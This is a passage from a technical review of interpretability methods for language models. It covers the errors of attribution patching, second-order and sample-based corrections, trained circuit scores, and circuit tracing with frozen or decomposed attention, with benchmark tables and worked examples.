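| Random order | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 |
| With integrated gradients, path between activations | 1.30 |
| With integrated gradients, path between inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that favour the wrong answer, because it then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A higher score therefore does not always mean a closer match. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues ignored signs when they computed this distance, so they suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing positive from negative contributions.

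### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error of attribution patching itself. Let δ = a′ − a be the change in an activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to that activation. Taylor's theorem splits the error into two parts:

actual effect − estimate = ½·δ·(Hδ) + remainder

If H changes at a limited rate along the way from a to a′, the remainder is at most a constant times the cube of δ's length. For small changes, the second-order term is therefore the main error. Dividing its size by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score:

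R = |δ·(Hδ)| / (2·|δ·∇M|)

A score well below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The saturated attention weight has a score of about 6.

Zhang and Wang used the score to find estimates that were off by more than half, across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, they flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. The score worked much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, or the quarter with the smallest changes in activation.

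One might expect the curvature to come from the patched neuron's own activation function f. Let h be the function that the rest of the network computes from the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the second derivative of M = h(f(z)) is

h′(f(z))·f″(z) + h″(f(z))·f′(z)²

A correction based only on f″(z) omits the second term, which comes from the curvature of the network after the neuron. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature in three model families, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with f″(z) produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

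Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier repairs fall short because they address only local curvature. Their result is strong evidence against using f″(z) but weaker evidence against AtP\*, which recomputes the attention softmax exactly and does not use f″(z). They left AtP\* and RelP out of their comparison because those methods score components of a different size.

### The second-order correction

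Their own correction adds ½·δ·(Hδ) to the estimate. H can be enormous, but the correction requires only its product with δ. One backward pass computes the gradient in a form that can be differentiated, and a second differentiates the dot product of this gradient with δ, which gives Hδ. Including the forward pass, this takes about three times as much compute as one ordinary backward pass.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several equal steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at each one. On the saturated attention weight, where the actual change is −0.995, attribution patching gives −0.030, while their method gives −0.206 with one step and −0.991 with five.

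They tested the correction mainly on attention heads, using the name task and prompts about facts. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here averages the gradient at ten points between a and a′.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
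|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |

Among models with at least 8 billion parameters, the error fell most for Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, where five steps reduced it by 82% and a single step by 57%. On the same model's factual prompts, five steps reduced the error by only 8%. In Pythia-410M, a single step went too far and more than doubled the error.

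By completeness, integrated gradients along this path should match the actual effect if it uses enough points. In the factual results, however, its error levelled off at about 40% in Gemma-2-2B, as did that of the five-step correction. The output may change very abruptly along the path, or the error may have another source.

GIM did worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks but did much better on the circuit benchmark. One would expect this from a method that estimates joint effects. Zhang and Wang also see it as a sign that accuracy for single components and accuracy for connections are different aims.

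The correction can reveal a head that attribution patching misses. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged the estimate, and the correction raised the head to 12th.

Compute limits this correction more than the comparison with one backward pass suggests. Attribution patching uses one backward pass for all heads, but the correction needs separate passes for each head, two for a single step and ten for five steps. Activation patching needs only one forward pass per head and has no approximation error, so for a single head the correction seems to use no less compute than measuring the effect directly. It does use much less than integrated gradients, which would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task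 on the larger models.

Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the exact reliability score already contains δ·(Hδ), so anyone who has computed it for a component can apply the one-step correction without extra computation. Flagging should save the most computation when the correction takes several steps.

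### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use activation patching to correct the estimates. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of neurons, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. It uses its remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

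In Gemma-2-9B, they measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer tested. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same computing time only on the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP also had a lower error than the second-order correction and integrated gradients in the settings they tried. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

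Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%, without any measurements on the new prompts. But the same approach increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task.

### Learning which components to keep

*Matryoshka attribution* also goes beyond a single gradient, by training the importance scores. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives every component a score, which starts at zero. In each training step, it does the following:

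1. It picks a random number k and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
2. It mixes each component's activation with its value from the other prompt. A mask value of 1 keeps the component as it is, and 0 replaces it completely.
3. It runs the model and adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the original answer survives better.

Because k varies, training produces one ranking for circuits of all sizes. The method is closely related to older ones. The gradient in its first step is a form of gradient times input. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training accounts for how the components interact under many different masks.

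The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* also argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply, because the user chooses the training goal directly instead of relying on axioms.

These numbers make the lead look clearer than it is, because the method trains its scores to maximise the logit difference, which is also what the benchmark measures. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. *Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges that the score has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large circuits. The paper proposes a measure that counts how often the circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight, and reports good results on this measure too.

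Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a similar problem in distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation vector to patch. On one benchmark, patching the learned part typically had two to three times the effect of patching the whole vector. They prove that, to first order, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. If the whole has an effect of 2 and the learned part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −1. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the method to match the whole vector's effect instead of maximising the learned part's effect. Matryoshka attribution, which they did not study, also has a training goal that rewards larger effects.

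### Where the plain estimate was good enough

For some purposes, attribution patching works well enough without correction. Zhang and Wang found that it identified 95% of the 20 most important heads on the name task in GPT-2. For MLP neurons patched after their activation function, the second-order correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%. A single correction step also changes little about which heads rank highest overall, and it mainly helps with heads near the cut-off.

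de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used plain attribution patching to predict behaviour. They gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits but 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian. For each model and format, they took the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average scores as the circuit.

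Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. Within a model, sums that engaged the digit circuit more strongly were more often correct. Activation patching confirmed that this link did not depend on the linear approximation. The study averages scores over up to 2,000 sums and selects large groups of neurons, so errors in single estimates matter less than they would when ranking five heads on one prompt.

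Most of these tests use short prompts built from templates. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes on ordinary benchmarks, including tasks with prompts of about 12,000 tokens. They used relevance propagation to explain the difference in logits between a wrong token and an alternative that would have led to the right answer. They found a clear pair of such tokens for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark, and the explanations were informative for only some of those.

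### Circuit tracing with frozen attention

Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), also relies on holding attention constant in the backward pass. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of millions of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, which they call features, respond to a recognisable concept, such as being inside an acronym. For the prompt under study, they add a correction for the substitute's errors so that the outputs match the original model's exactly.

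They then freeze the attention weights and the normalising factors at the values they had on that prompt. The influence of one feature on the input of another is now linear:

contribution = (activity of the earlier feature) × (derivative of the later feature's input)

The derivative treats everything frozen as constant. The contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the correction terms add up exactly to the later feature's input. The resulting graph traces an answer back to the words of the prompt. Fixing the activation pattern makes a ReLU network linear in the same way.

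The two cases differ when the input changes slightly. A small enough change leaves a ReLU network's activation pattern as it is, but attention weights vary smoothly with almost any change. If a head passes on s·v, a small change in the input alters its output by

s·(change in v) + (change in s)·v

Freezing the attention weights keeps only the first term. The graph therefore shows contributions under the attention weights the model used. These contributions can differ from the model's sensitivity to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

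In one example, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces the answer to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by steering attention, which the graph leaves out.

### Explaining where attention goes

The part a graph leaves out can be the most important one. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the original graph links this answer directly to the letter "B" in the prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this link does not explain why the model attended to "B" instead of "A" or "C".

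Their method breaks down an attention score, which is a product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features. The terms, including those for constants and errors, add up to the score. For the question about the war, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the position of option B. When the researchers suppressed this feature there and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

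In another example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys made the model predict other typical aunt names, but the researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the intervention.

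Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they explain the scores but not how positions compete. This matters because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, just as adding the same function to all of a classifier's logits doesn't change its probabilities. A pair of features that adds 10 to every score would top the list of terms without affecting where the head attends.

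*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that accounts for competition between tokens in the softmax by explaining a head's attention weight. ACC++ splits the vectors that the head reads into small signals from earlier components and uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the weight. It then removes them in order, starting with the largest effect, and recomputes the softmax each time until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals produces a circuit for one prompt.

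An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for softmax and selected signals less precisely. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, its circuits had 7,086 connections on average, compared with 215 for ACC++. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal and checked whether the description fitted new examples. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B were interpretable.
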